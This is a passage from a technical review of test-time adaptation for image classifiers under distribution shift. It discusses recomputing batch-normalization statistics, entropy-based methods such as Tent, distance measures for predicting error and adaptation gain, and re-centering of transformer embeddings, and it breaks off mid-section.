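The network misclassifies about 24% of clean photographs when it uses its source statistics and almost 94% when it uses statistics from noisy images, even though its learned weights are the same. The statistics that help most on noisy images are therefore nearly useless on clean ones. When a batch contains several kinds of corruption, its statistics are a compromise that doesn't suit any of them well.

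Corruptions within a family have more similar statistics than corruptions from different families. When Schneider and colleagues plotted the corruptions so that those with similar statistics lay close together, the noise, blur and weather families each formed a group. The digital corruptions did not, which is unsurprising because they include both contrast changes and JPEG compression.

Nado and colleagues showed that the statistics depend much more on the corruption than on the individual images. They computed means and variances on the first batch of 500 images with a given corruption and severity, then reused them for all later batches with the same corruption and severity. Performance was only marginally worse than when they recomputed the statistics for every batch.

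Changing the corruption over time is also harmless if each batch contains only one. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) describes a stream of 256 CIFAR-10-C batches that cycled through six corruptions in blocks of 32. Recomputation scored 72.46% on the first block of Gaussian noise and exactly the same on the second, 160 batches later. It used only the current batch's statistics, so the corruptions in between had no effect.

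One result seems to contradict the shuffling experiment. Nado and colleagues mixed as many as 19 corruptions in batches of 500 and found that recomputation still improved calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and its accuracy. They measured calibration by expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. A group with 90% confidence and 60% accuracy has a gap of 0.3.

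However, recomputation can improve calibration without repairing the features. On ImageNet-V2, it reduced calibration error from 0.085 to 0.065 while accuracy fell by 3.7 points. On Stylized ImageNet, Burns and Steinhardt found that calibration error fell from 0.309 to 0.129, while accuracy rose by only 3.1 points. In a mixed batch, differences between the corruptions can increase a channel's variance, and dividing by a larger standard deviation makes its normalized values smaller. This could make an overconfident network less confident without helping it recognize more objects.

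ImageNet-R mixes paintings, toys, origami and tattoos, so the shuffled corruptions are arguably a fairer comparison for it than corruptions presented one at a time. Renditions gained 3.9 points, while the shuffled corruptions gained 0.2. Schneider and colleagues classify ImageNet-R as a systematic shift despite its variety. Its pictures may share features that photographs lack, such as flat colors or plain backgrounds, and recomputation could correct for these in all the pictures at once.

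ImageNet-Sketch could help decide between the two explanations, because it contains only one kind of rendition. Sketches should gain more than the mixed renditions of ImageNet-R if uniformity matters most, but the gain should stay small if high-level features limit it. None of the three groups reports a recomputation result for ImageNet-Sketch.

### Differences among corruptions

Gains differ widely among low-level shifts, even when each corruption has its own statistics. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, recomputing the statistics on CIFAR-10-C added an average of 25.9 points for noise, 14.4 for blur, 7.3 for digital damage and 4.6 for weather.

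The order of the corruption families by gain also changes between datasets. Blur has the second-largest gain on CIFAR-10-C but the smallest on ImageNet-C. Weather has the smallest gain on CIFAR-10-C, less than half of the 10.0 points it gains on ImageNet-C. A corruption's family is therefore a poor predictor of the size of the gain, even if every family fits the low-level description.

Much of the variation again reflects how much accuracy there is to recover. On CIFAR-10-C, this grows with severity:

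| Severity | Before adaptation | After recomputation | Gain (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 3.5 | 26% |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 11.6 | 46% |
| 5 | 56.5 | 79.6 | 23.1 | 53% |

The share of errors removed also rises with severity, so the larger gains do not come only from a lower starting point. At low severity, the network would make many of the same errors on clean images, and recomputation cannot correct those. At high severity, the corruption causes most of the errors. In the hardest condition, impulse noise at severity 5, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 63.7%.

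Recomputing the statistics can raise accuracy as little on a mild corruption as on a natural shift like ImageNet-R, so a small gain in points doesn't by itself show that a shift is high-level. Unlike with a mild corruption, the network starts with low accuracy on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, and recomputation still recovers little of the lost accuracy.

### Natural low-level shifts

Natural shifts that mainly change how images are recorded could help test whether the success on ImageNet-C depends on the corruptions being synthetic. If recomputing feature statistics works because a shift is low-level and uniform, it should also help when a hospital changes its scanner or a car gets a new camera.

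Tissue slides are among the most promising cases. One laboratory's stain and scanner affect all its slides, so the shift is systematic as well as low-level. Schneider and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive normalization helped to remove such differences. Lee and colleagues had success retraining only the network's first layer, which also supports this view. However, that layer can learn new combinations of colors, so their result doesn't show how much updating the means and variances alone would help.

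The street scenes on which Lim and colleagues tested their learned mixture are a less clear case. Cityscapes and Mapillary differ in cameras, but also in places, traffic and viewpoints. Full recomputation lowered the score there, but it used only two images at a time, so the drop may be due more to the small batch size than to the kind of shift.

Dünkel and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 was less accurate on photographs of real fog, rain and snow than on generated versions, even when the generated weather was strong. They had trained the model on OOD-CV, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object with labels for conditions such as weather. On the generated pictures, accuracy stayed near 95% up to a moderate strength and then fell, most of all for fog.

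One comparison found that synthetic and natural weather images differ in difficulty, which was attributed to other changes in the real photographs, including image quality, size and noise. Real snow can also cover part of an object, and fog hides distant things more than near ones. Weather in a photograph is therefore neither purely low-level nor uniform across the image, and a gain on synthetic fog may not carry over to real fog. The comparison did not include adaptation, so it shows only the difference in difficulty.

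Recomputation also helps on data that are not images, which is evidence against tying its benefit to edges and textures. Nado and colleagues tested a network that predicts clicks on online advertisements, using artificially corrupted records from the advertising company Criteo. The network's performance declined as the corruption increased, and recomputation slowed the decline. These records have no colors or edges, so the benefit cannot come from correcting low-level visual features. It is easier to explain if recomputation corrects any shift that moves many inputs in the same way, as changes in brightness and blur do in images.

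### Adaptation that also learns from predictions

A small gain from recomputing means and variances might mean that unlabeled images cannot help with a shift, or only that changing these statistics is not enough. Methods that also learn from the network's own predictions can help tell which is true.

Tent is the simplest of them. After recomputing the statistics, it trains each channel's scale and offset to make the predictions more confident, which means lowering their entropy,

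$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. For two classes, equal probabilities give an entropy of 0.69, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. Lowering the entropy therefore pushes the network toward clearer decisions, whether or not they are right.

Tent still applies only one multiplication and one addition to each channel, but it chooses the two numbers partly by their effect on the predictions, while recomputation only matches a mean and a variance. If Tent improved renditions much more than recomputation did, the problem would be the matching rule. If Tent also gained little but a method that changes the filters without labels gained a lot, the limit would be the use of a single scale and offset for each channel.

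On CIFAR-10-C, almost all of Tent's benefit comes from recomputing the statistics. Tent gained an average of 13.3 points, and recomputation alone gained 12.2. Tent's small advantage is probably real, because it had the higher average at all five severities and in all four corruption families. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* cautions that the confidence intervals overlap, but they mostly reflect differences between corruptions, which affect both methods alike. The advantage was largest in the hardest condition, where Tent reached 67.0% and recomputation 63.7%.

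A third method in the comparison, EATA, learns only from images whose predictions are fairly confident. It gained 12.3 points, almost the same as recomputing the statistics. In this implementation, the filter apparently left so few images to learn from that most of the gain came from the new statistics.

These figures are for corruptions, where recomputation already works well and learning can add less. For renditions, the closest evidence in these studies comes from training with labels. Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal parts of ImageNet photographs and generated pictures from their benchmark. The model's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 37.6% on ImageNet-R but fell from 80.2% to 78.1% on the ImageNet validation set.

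The 10.3-point gain on ImageNet-R is well above the 3.9 points that Schneider and colleagues obtained from recomputation, although the two networks started from different accuracies. The generated pictures changed styles but largely kept the layout, so better handling of appearance alone can considerably improve accuracy on renditions. Part of the difficulty that remains after recomputation therefore comes from appearance rather than changed shapes. The fine-tuning shows that changing the weights can help, but it used known classes and styles modeled on those in ImageNet-R, so it doesn't show that a network could find those changes from unlabeled images.

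Mixed shifts remain a problem for methods that learn from predictions. In *MoETTA*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used Tent to adapt a vision transformer separately to each of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, then compared the directions in which its parameters moved. The cosine similarity between the directions for two corruptions averaged 0.69 and was close to zero for some pairs. An update that helps with one corruption may therefore do little for another.

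Even 0.69 may overstate the agreement, because all the adaptations start from the same parameters. If the starting point and two end points are independent random draws from one distribution in many dimensions, the two movements have an expected similarity of about 0.5, even though the end points are unrelated. Fan and colleagues derive the same limit under a similar assumption.

The paper also cites a strong existing method whose accuracy fell from 71.3% to 65.9% when corruptions arrived mixed instead of one at a time. The transformer normalizes each image separately, so a distorted batch mean cannot be the cause. The paper's own method keeps several sets of normalization parameters and learns to choose one for each image, which lets the network adapt differently to different corruptions. The paper reports that this method outperformed the earlier ones on mixed corruptions and on a broader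 mixture that adds ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch.

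## Does the distance predict error or adaptation gain?

A distance between source and target statistics could predict a network's error before adaptation, its error afterwards, or the adaptation gain, which is the difference between the two. A distance can track both errors without tracking the gain. Suppose a network misclassifies 40% of mildly blurred images and 70% of severely blurred ones, and adaptation lowers these errors to 30% and 60%. A distance that grows with the blur would rise with both errors, but the gain would be 10 points at either strength.

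### Predicting errors on corruptions

Schneider and colleagues tested how well the distance predicts the two errors of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. They averaged the normalized Wasserstein distance over all layers to get one number for each corruption and severity. ImageNet-C has one held-out corruption for each family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter for weather, and saturation for digital damage. For each family, they fitted a line to the distances and known errors at the held-out corruption's five severities, then used it to predict the errors on the family's other corruptions from their distances alone.

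The table gives average errors in percent. The deviation is the average size of the difference between predicted and actual error, in points.

| Family | Before: actual | Before: predicted | Deviation | After: actual | After: predicted | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 73.3 | 69.7 | 5.8 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 4.1 |
| Digital | 54.4 | 52.0 | 7.0 | 41.5 | 39.8 | 4.1 |
| Blur | 64.9 | 54.5 | 11.0 | 55.7 | 53.3 | 5.7 |
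| Weather | 53.9 | 42.9 | 11.2 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 7.8 |

For noise and digital damage, these predictions are good enough to distinguish a mild problem from a severe one. For blur and weather, they greatly underestimate the error before adaptation. The weather predictions are 10.9 points too low on average, which accounts for nearly all of the 11.2-point deviation.

A user of the method has to know the corruption's family, although Schneider and colleagues suggest that it needs no information about the test domain, because the fitted lines differ between families. At a distance of 1.5, they give an error of 39% for noise, 45% for weather, 56% for blur and 62% for digital damage.

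The lines also fail for very small shifts. At a distance of zero they give errors between −0.7% and 6.4%, although the network misclassifies about 24% of clean photographs. The true relationship must therefore flatten as the distance approaches zero. The lines are least reliable for very mild corruptions, where a user would most need to know whether to adapt because recomputation sometimes lowers accuracy.

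The predictions for the adapted and unadapted networks use the same distances between source and target statistics, even though the adapted network no longer uses the source statistics. Its error still rises with distance, by 18 to 43 points per unit in the fitted lines. If the wrong means and variances had caused all the damage, the error would have stayed near 24% at every distance. The distance therefore also tracks damage that recomputing the statistics doesn't repair, probably because a stronger corruption both moves the statistics further and destroys more of the patterns in the image.

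### Calculating the gain

Schneider and colleagues did not fit the gain itself, but their published lines allow a rough calculation. The figures in this subsection are arithmetic from their results. Subtracting a line's intercept from the family's average predicted error, then dividing by the slope, gives the family's average distance. For noise, this is

$$\frac{69.68 - 1.68}{24.66} \approx 2.8 .$$

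Subtracting the predicted error after adaptation from the predicted error before it gives a predicted gain.

| Family | Implied average distance | Actual gain | Gain predicted from the two lines | Gain on the held-out corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2.8 | 14.9 | 14.6 | 13.3 |
| Blur | 1.5 | 9.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Weather | 1.4 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| Digital | 1.2 | 12.8 | 12.2 | 7.0 |

Noise has the largest distance and the largest gain, but digital corruptions have the smallest distance and the second-largest gain. The correlation between distance and gain across the four families is about 0.7, but only because of noise. Among the other three families, the gain falls as the distance rises. Distance doesn't predict the share of errors removed any better. Recomputation removed 24% of the errors on digital corruptions, 20% on noise, 19% on weather and 14% on blur.

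The predicted gain for noise is accurate partly because two underestimates cancel. The lines underestimate the error by 3.6 points before adaptation and 3.4 points after it, so the predicted gain is only about 0.2 points too low. For blur, they underestimate the error by 10.4 points before adaptation but only 2.4 points after it, so the predicted gain is about 8 points too low.

Gaussian blur, the held-out corruption for that family, is a poor guide to the others. Recomputation reduced its average error by less than one point, from 58.1% to 57.4%. With $d$ as the distance, subtracting its two fitted lines gives

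$$\text{gain} = 8.8 - 5.2\,d ,$$

which means that the gain shrinks as the shift grows and is largest when there is no shift to correct. In the other three families, the corresponding formula rises with distance.

A simple alternative assumes that every corruption in a family gains as much as the held-out one. Its predictions differ from the actual family averages by 4.2 points on average, compared with 3.0 points for the fitted lines, so the distance adds some information. Using the distance helps most for digital corruptions, where it raises the prediction from 7.0 to 12.2 points, close to the actual 12.8, but it makes the prediction for weather worse.

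The four family averages show that a larger distance does not always bring a larger gain, but they are too few to estimate how strong the relationship is, and a different held-out corruption could have produced quite different lines. They also don't show how gain varies with distance within a single corruption. On CIFAR-10-C, the average gain rises with severity, and Schneider and colleagues found that distances on ImageNet-C generally do too. The distance may therefore predict gains reasonably well when only the severity of a corruption changes, although Gaussian blur appears to be an exception. Fitting the gains to the distances for all 95 combinations of corruption and severity would be a much stronger test.

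### Natural shifts

For shifts other than corruptions, the closest evidence is about error before adaptation. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tried to predict how much accuracy a classifier would lose on a new set of unlabeled images. They tested 12 networks, including AlexNet, ResNet-152 and several trained for robustness.

For each network, they measured the difference between the ImageNet validation images and each shifted set, then fitted a line to predict the known loss of accuracy from this difference. In the main experiment, they fitted the line on noise, weather and digital corruptions and tested it on blurs, four further corruptions and six natural sets: three versions of ImageNet-V2, a set of video frames, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. They compared only images from classes that both sets contained, so missing classes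 did not affect the distances.

They took most of their measures from the features just before the final classifier:

- Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of the features. It is essentially the Wasserstein distance that Schneider and colleagues used, but it includes correlations between features and does not divide by the source standard deviation.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), in the version used here, is the length of the difference between the two average feature vectors.
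- Discriminator accuracy measures how well a separate linear classifier can tell the two image sets apart. Guillory and colleagues summarized it in two ways, one of them the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

They also proposed a measure called the difference of confidences, which uses the network's predictions instead of its features. A network's confidence in an image is the probability it assigns to its chosen class. The measure is the average confidence on the validation images minus the average on the new images. If confidence falls from 85% to 60%, the difference is 25 points, and the fitted line converts this into an expected loss of accuracy.

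The table shows the average size of the prediction errors, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Method | Other corruptions | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no loss of accuracy | 32.8 | 23.4 |
| Use average confidence as the accuracy | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| MMD | 4.9 | 10.4 |
| Discriminator AUC | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Difference of confidences | 3.9 | 5.0 |

On unfamiliar corruptions, the Fréchet distance predicted accuracy as well as the difference of confidences did. On natural shifts, its prediction error was almost three times as large, and the network's average confidence was a more accurate predictor. Including correlations, as Schneider and colleagues had suggested, therefore did not make the distance reliable on natural shifts, at least in the last layer.

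Guillory and colleagues suggest that the distances may mainly capture information about synthetic shifts, or that a line fitted on corruptions may be the wrong line for natural shifts. Their additional results partly support the second explanation. When they fitted the lines on natural shifts and tested them on the two groups of corruptions, the Fréchet distance had errors of 5.6 and 4.5 points, compared with 7.0 and 9.6 for the difference of confidences. The distance is evidently somewhat related to accuracy on natural shifts, but the relationship learned from corruptions does not transfer well.

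The paper describes the Fréchet distance and MMD as apparently "non-informative" when all 12 networks are plotted together. This is partly because the scale of the features can differ greatly between networks. For a single ResNet-18, the correlations were considerably higher, and the prediction errors in the table come from lines fitted separately to each network.

A mean and a covariance can also fail to show why accuracy drops. If a new set contains more photographs that fall between two classes, some will move toward one class and some toward the other, so the average may barely change even though the network's confidence falls on each of them. This may be what happens on ImageNet-V2, where accuracy drops but recomputation finds no systematic shift to correct. The discriminator has the opposite problem, because it can learn to tell sketches from photographs by differences that don't affect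 the predicted class.

Even predictions based on the difference of confidences were off by 39 points on the deliberately difficult ImageNet-A, compared with 71 for those based on the Fréchet distance. Confidence would also be unsafe for choosing between an adapted and an unadapted network, because recomputation changes confidence directly. On ImageNet-V2, for example, recomputation improved calibration but lowered accuracy.

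*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared models instead of shifts. It evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions and calculated each model's effective robustness, which is its accuracy on a shifted set minus the accuracy expected from its score on ordinary ImageNet images. If a model is expected to reach 65% on ImageNet-V2 but reaches 67%, its effective robustness is two percentage points.

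Effective robustness to corruptions was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 ($r = 0.24$). Robustness to corruptions therefore helps a network little on newly collected photographs, which fits the view that the two shifts harm networks in different ways. However, a network trained with the synthetic augmentations of DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on the renditions of ImageNet-R, so part of the difficulty of renditions may be similar to that of corruptions.

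### Early and late distances

Averaging the distance over layers discards information about which layers the shift affects, and the low-level account depends on that information. Suppose one shift has a distance of 2 in an early layer and 0 in a late layer, and another has the reverse. Both average 1, but the low-level account predicts a large adaptation gain for the first and a small one for the second.

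Schneider and colleagues published distances for separate layers but used only their average to predict error. Guillory and colleagues used a single late layer and did not compare it with earlier ones. None of the works discussed here tests whether distance in early layers predicts adaptation gain better than distance in late layers. The claim that layer-wise distances predict gain is therefore largely untested, and the results with averaged distances support it only weakly.

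A useful test would include natural shifts as well as corruptions, predict the gain on shifts left out of the fit, and compare the distances with a simpler predictor, the error before adaptation. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, the average gain on CIFAR-10-C rose by about 0.64 points for every extra point of initial error across the five severities. But this relationship does not carry over to other kinds of shift. Schneider and colleagues' ResNet-50 had similar initial errors on ImageNet-C blur (64.9%) and ImageNet-R (63.8%), but gained 9.2 points on blur and 3.9 on ImageNet-R.

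### Predicting benefit or harm without labels

In *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, Jhawar and Wang (2026) ask whether one can tell from unlabeled images if adaptation will help. They begin with a case where this is possible. As in the label-shift example of Burns and Steinhardt, the sign of a single feature separates two equally common classes. The feature is normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$ and has mean $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. A shift then adds $\delta$ to every value. The user can keep the threshold at zero or move it to the average of $n$ unlabeled target values.

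The cost of keeping the old threshold grows with the shift. The cost of moving it comes only from sampling error, so it does not depend on the shift. Jhawar and Wang prove that the two costs are equal at exactly one size of shift, which for large $n$ is approximately

$$\delta_c \approx \frac{\sqrt{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

Moving the threshold is worthwhile once the shift exceeds the standard error of the new mean, which is the feature's standard deviation over both classes together divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of values. This means the squared normalized distance must exceed about $1/n$, or 0.01 for 100 values. The distance predicts whether adaptation helps in this model, but only because the model assumes that every value moves by the same amount.

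Without that assumption, the same change in the mean can require opposite decisions. Let $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, as in the label-shift example, so the source has mean 0 and variance 5. The target mean can rise to 1 because every value increases by 1, or because the positive class grows from half to three quarters of the data. The table shows both cases with unlimited target data.

| Cause of the new mean | Target variance | Squared normalized distance | Error with old threshold | Error with new threshold |
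|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value rises by 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Positive class becomes more common | 4 | 0.21 | 2.3% | 11.9% |

The distances are almost identical, but adaptation lowers the error by 5.7 points in one case and raises it by 9.6 in the other. The variances differ, so a method that examined them separately could tell these two cases apart. Jhawar and Wang also construct two cases that no method could tell apart from unlabeled inputs, because the inputs have exactly the same distribution. Adapting lowers the expected loss from 0.56 to 0.25 in one and raises it from 0.21 to 0.53 in the other. If both cases are equally likely, any method that uses only the inputs will be wrong about whether to adapt at least half the time, however many images it has. Predicting gain without labels therefore requires some assumption about the kind of shift.

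Jhawar and Wang tested a practical version of this problem on CIFAR-100-C and on DomainNet-126, which contains natural shifts between image domains. For each test condition, they compared the unadapted network with four adaptation methods, including recomputed normalization statistics. In matched conditions, they used the same images in a different order. Reordering the images changed the mix of classes in each batch, which could change which method worked best. Summaries of the whole image set could not reveal these reversals because they don't depend on order. A single distance computed over all target images would have the same weakness. Summaries of how the network's outputs changed over time could reveal the reversals, although this advantage sometimes disappeared when the order of the images varied randomly.

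Several existing methods are designed to make this choice without labels. As Jhawar and Wang describe them, AETTA and TTALine estimate the accuracy of an adapted network, while MORPHEUS predicts the best adaptation method in advance from the entropy of the predictions and the geometry of the features. None of these methods tests the layer-wise distance. Kimura comes closer by deriving the optimal weight for mixing old and new statistics, but a more accurate mean does not guarantee more accurate predictions, for example under label shift.

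A few labels can resolve cases that unlabeled images cannot. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) introduces PORTAL, which uses a small number of target labels to choose among the predictions of several methods. It stops requesting labels when no remaining label could change the choice, or when the possible improvement is too small to justify another label. It also reuses earlier labels while the relationships between classes remain stable.

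Measuring a modest gain directly can take many labels. Suppose the adapted network alone is right on 12.5% of the images and the unadapted network alone on 7.5%, so the true gain is 5 points. With 100 labeled images chosen at random, the standard error of the estimated gain is about 4.4 points, and with 400 it is still 2.2. Images on which both networks predict the same class don't help decide between them, so a user who can label only a few images should choose ones where the predictions differ.

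## Evidence from transformers, other normalizers and large-scale pretraining

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that store BN statistics. If corruptions shift features in a way that a simple correction can undo, networks with other kinds of normalization should have a similar shift. If outdated BN statistics were the only problem, these networks would have no comparable shift to correct.

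Group normalization and layer normalization, two common alternatives to BN, compute new statistics for each image and store none, so there are none to replace at test time. Group normalization divides a layer's channels into groups and normalizes each group with one mean and one variance from the image. Layer normalization uses all the features of one image or, in a transformer, all the features of one image patch.

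Recomputing normalization statistics doesn't always correct a shift. In group normalization, if a corruption raises one channel in a group by 3 and lowers another by 3, the group's mean doesn't change and both channels stay displaced. BN with recomputed statistics would correct each channel separately. Layer normalization has a similar weakness. If a patch has 768 features with mean 0 and variance 1, and a corruption raises one of them from 0 to 10, the mean rises by only 0.013 and the displaced feature is still about 9.4 after normalization.

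### Networks without batch normalization

Schneider and colleagues trained ResNets of three sizes with group normalization, and three more with Fixup, a weight initialization method that lets a ResNet train without normalization layers. The table shows their mCE on ImageNet-C.

| Normalization | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN, source statistics | 76.7 | 69.0 | 69.3 |
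| BN, recomputed statistics | 62.2 | 59.1 | 58.0 |
| Group normalization | 72.4 | 67.6 | 65.4 |
| None (Fixup) | 72.0 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

Both alternatives did slightly better than BN with source statistics, but recomputed BN beat them by 7 to 10 points at every size. Schneider and colleagues conclude that BN is not the reason these networks are vulnerable to corruptions. In their interpretation, corruptions also shift the features of the other networks, but the model's parameters absorb the shift, which makes it harder to correct.

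The Fixup results support the first part of this conclusion, since networks without BN still made many errors. They don't show that a shift in means and variances caused those errors, because Schneider and colleagues compared error rates rather than feature statistics, and a corruption that destroys edges and textures would harm any network. The similar scores for Fixup and group normalization suggest that per-image statistics give little protection against corruptions.

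On other test sets, the ranking changes. This table gives the accuracy of the ResNet-50s in percent.

| Test set | BN, source statistics | BN, recomputed statistics | Group normalization | Fixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, shuffled | 38.9 | 39.1 | 42.7 | 43.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.8 | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 21.8 | 24.0 | 29.2 | 28.5 |

Recomputed BN loses its advantage when the corruptions arrive mixed, but mixing doesn't affect the other two networks. On ObjectNet, both of those networks do much better than BN. Per-image normalization can't be the reason, because one of them, Fixup, doesn't use it. The training may have differed, since Schneider and colleagues trained those two networks themselves but took the BN network from a software library.

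ImageNet-R is the only one of these sets on which group normalization clearly beats Fixup. Renditions differ greatly in color and contrast, and group normalization can adjust to each picture separately. This result would fit the view that renditions are hard partly because of their low-level statistics, although a comparison of two networks is weak evidence for it.

### Pretraining on billions of images

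Schneider and colleagues also tested ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNet that stores BN statistics. Recomputing those statistics lowered the mCE of the 32x8d version from 66.6 to 56.7 when the model had trained only on ImageNet. When the same architecture had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, recomputation lowered mCE only from 51.7 to 51.6. For the larger 32x48d version, also pretrained on Instagram, recomputation raised mCE from 45.7 to 47.3.

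Another ResNeXt-101, trained with the augmentation methods DeepAugment and AugMix, started at an mCE of 44.5, similar to that of the pretrained networks, and recomputation lowered it to 38.0. Having fewer errors to correct therefore does not alone explain why the gain vanished in the pretrained networks.

Schneider and colleagues infer that large-scale pretraining can remove the shift in means and variances between clean and corrupted images, because test-time adaptation did not improve the pretrained networks. They suggest that this partly explains why these networks generalize so well. However, they do not report layer-wise distances for them. The statistics might still shift without doing much damage if pretraining made the later layers less sensitive to the change. Instagram pictures vary widely in filters, lighting and compression, so the training data may have included many similar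 distortions.

In either case, a network can store BN statistics without benefiting from recomputing them. The pretrained networks still misclassified many corrupted images, and recomputing the means and variances did not correct these errors.

### A shared shift in transformer embeddings

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers, and updates these lists in a series of blocks. The last block's output provides an embedding, a single list of numbers for the whole image, which a linear classifier turns into class scores. In *NEO*, Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025) examined how corruptions move this embedding in three transformers, ViT-Small, ViT-Base and ViT-Large.

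ViT-Base embeddings have 768 dimensions. For each of 50,000 images, Murphy and colleagues found the dimension that differed most between the clean and corrupted versions. For contrast changes, fewer than 20 dimensions covered 95% of the images. For every corruption, fewer than 50 covered 80%. A corruption therefore seems to move many images in a similar way. However, these counts leave out how much the other dimensions changed.

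They then divided the movement of an image from class $c$ into three parts:

$$h(\tilde{x}) = h(x) + \Delta_G + \Delta_c + \delta$$

Here $h(x)$ and $h(\tilde{x})$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted image. $\Delta_G$ is the average movement of all images, $\Delta_c$ is the additional average movement of the class, and $\delta$ is specific to the image. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the average cosine similarity between clean and corrupted embeddings was −0.44. Subtracting $\Delta_G$ raised it to 0.51, and also subtracting $\Delta_c$ raised it only to 0.64.

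Calculating $\Delta_G$ requires clean images, which a user may not have. The paper's method, NEO, therefore subtracts the average embedding of the target images, updated as new batches arrive. This equals subtracting $\Delta_G$ if clean embeddings average to zero. Murphy and colleagues justify that assumption with neural collapse, a pattern that can emerge late in training, when the embeddings of each class gather around their own mean and the class means spread evenly around a common center. Under idealized conditions, including balanced classes, this center is zero. Real transformers only approximate the pattern, but subtracting the target average raised the cosine similarity to 0.49, almost as much as subtracting $\Delta_G$ itself.

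### What re-centering can change

Because the classifier is linear, re-centering is the same as adding a fixed correction to each class score. With classifier weights $W$, offsets $b$ and average target embedding $\tilde{\mu}$,

$$W(h - \tilde{\mu}) + b = Wh + (b - W\tilde{\mu}) .$$

Suppose a network scores a clean picture of a dog 4 for "dog" and 3 for "jellyfish", and a corruption adds 2 to every image's dog score and 5 to every image's jellyfish score. The network now scores the picture 6 for "dog" and 8 for "jellyfish", so it predicts jellyfish. Subtracting the added amounts restores the right answer. If the corruption had added 5 to both scores, the prediction would have stayed correct, however far the embedding had moved.

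A large shared shift therefore does not always reduce accuracy much. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, re-centering greatly improved the cosine similarity but raised accuracy only from 57.0% to 57.7%. The table shows ViT-Base's gains on different kinds of shift, with accuracies in percent. Murphy and colleagues used 512 images for each corruption at the highest severity.

| Test images | Before | After | Gain (points) |
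|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 57.1 | 57.8 | 0.7 |
| Blur | 45.1 | 47.6 | 2.5 |
| Weather | 67.1 | 69.8 | 2.7 |
| Contrast | 32.6 | 58.2 | 25.6 |
| Other digital corruptions | 60.4 | 62.4 | 2.0 |
| All of ImageNet-C | 55.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 59.2 | 60.3 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 45.4 | 47.2 | 1.8 |

Contrast alone accounts for almost half of the total gain on ImageNet-C. Accuracy on the other 14 corruptions rose by an average of 2.0 points, hardly more than on the sketches. The large gain on contrast is also unusual, since ViT-Small and ViT-Large gained only 3.7 and 3.2 points on it. On the complete test sets, re-centering raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by more than four points for at least one of the three transformers.

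Corruptions and sketches therefore differ less sharply in the final embedding than the low-level account would suggest. Sketches all lack color and texture, which could move their embeddings in a similar direction. The gain is slightly larger on sketches than on the mixed renditions of ImageNet-R, which also fits the idea that uniformity matters, but the confidence intervals are too wide to rely on this difference. Another disadvantage of ImageNet-R is that it has only 200 classes, whose clean embeddings may not average to zero.

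To test whether the classes share the shift, Murphy and colleagues calculated the average embedding of 50 images from a single class. Re-centering with this average raised accuracy on the other 999 classes of ImageNet-C by more than three points. Label shift could still do harm, because subtracting the average embedding of jellyfish images also removes what distinguishes jellyfish. The reported gain covers only the other classes.

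### Correcting the end of the network or the layers before it

NEO corrects only the final embedding, so its results don't show where the shift begins. Murphy and colleagues also tested it on a ResNet-50, with and without adapting the BN layers. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, re-centering alone raised average accuracy from 23.7% to 25.7%, and adding BN adaptation raised it to 31.5%. On fog, re-centering alone raised accuracy from 29.6% to 33.0%, and adding BN adaptation raised it to 56.1%. These results agree with the theoretical argument for correcting a shift before it passes through later layers.

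On the three kinds of noise, however, re-centering raised average accuracy from 21.6% to 23.8%, while the version with BN adaptation lowered it to 14.8%. Schneider and colleagues had found large gains on noise with the same architecture. The ResNet-50 in the newer study had a higher average accuracy before adaptation than other researchers usually report at this severity, so different training may explain the conflict. If so, the effect of recomputing BN statistics depends on the network's training as well as the kind of corruption.

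Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, followed features through all the blocks of a transformer. After each block they averaged the features over the patches, so an image passing through 12 blocks leaves a path of 12 points. One of their summaries of a path is the average length of its steps divided by the distance between its start and end:

$$\text{Mag} = \frac{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert}{\lVert h_L - h_0 \rVert}$$

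where $h_0$ is the input to the first block and $h_l$ the average after block $l$. Two steps of length 3 and 4 in a straight line give $3.5/7 = 0.5$, and the same steps at a right angle give $3.5/5 = 0.7$. The other summary uses angles instead of lengths.

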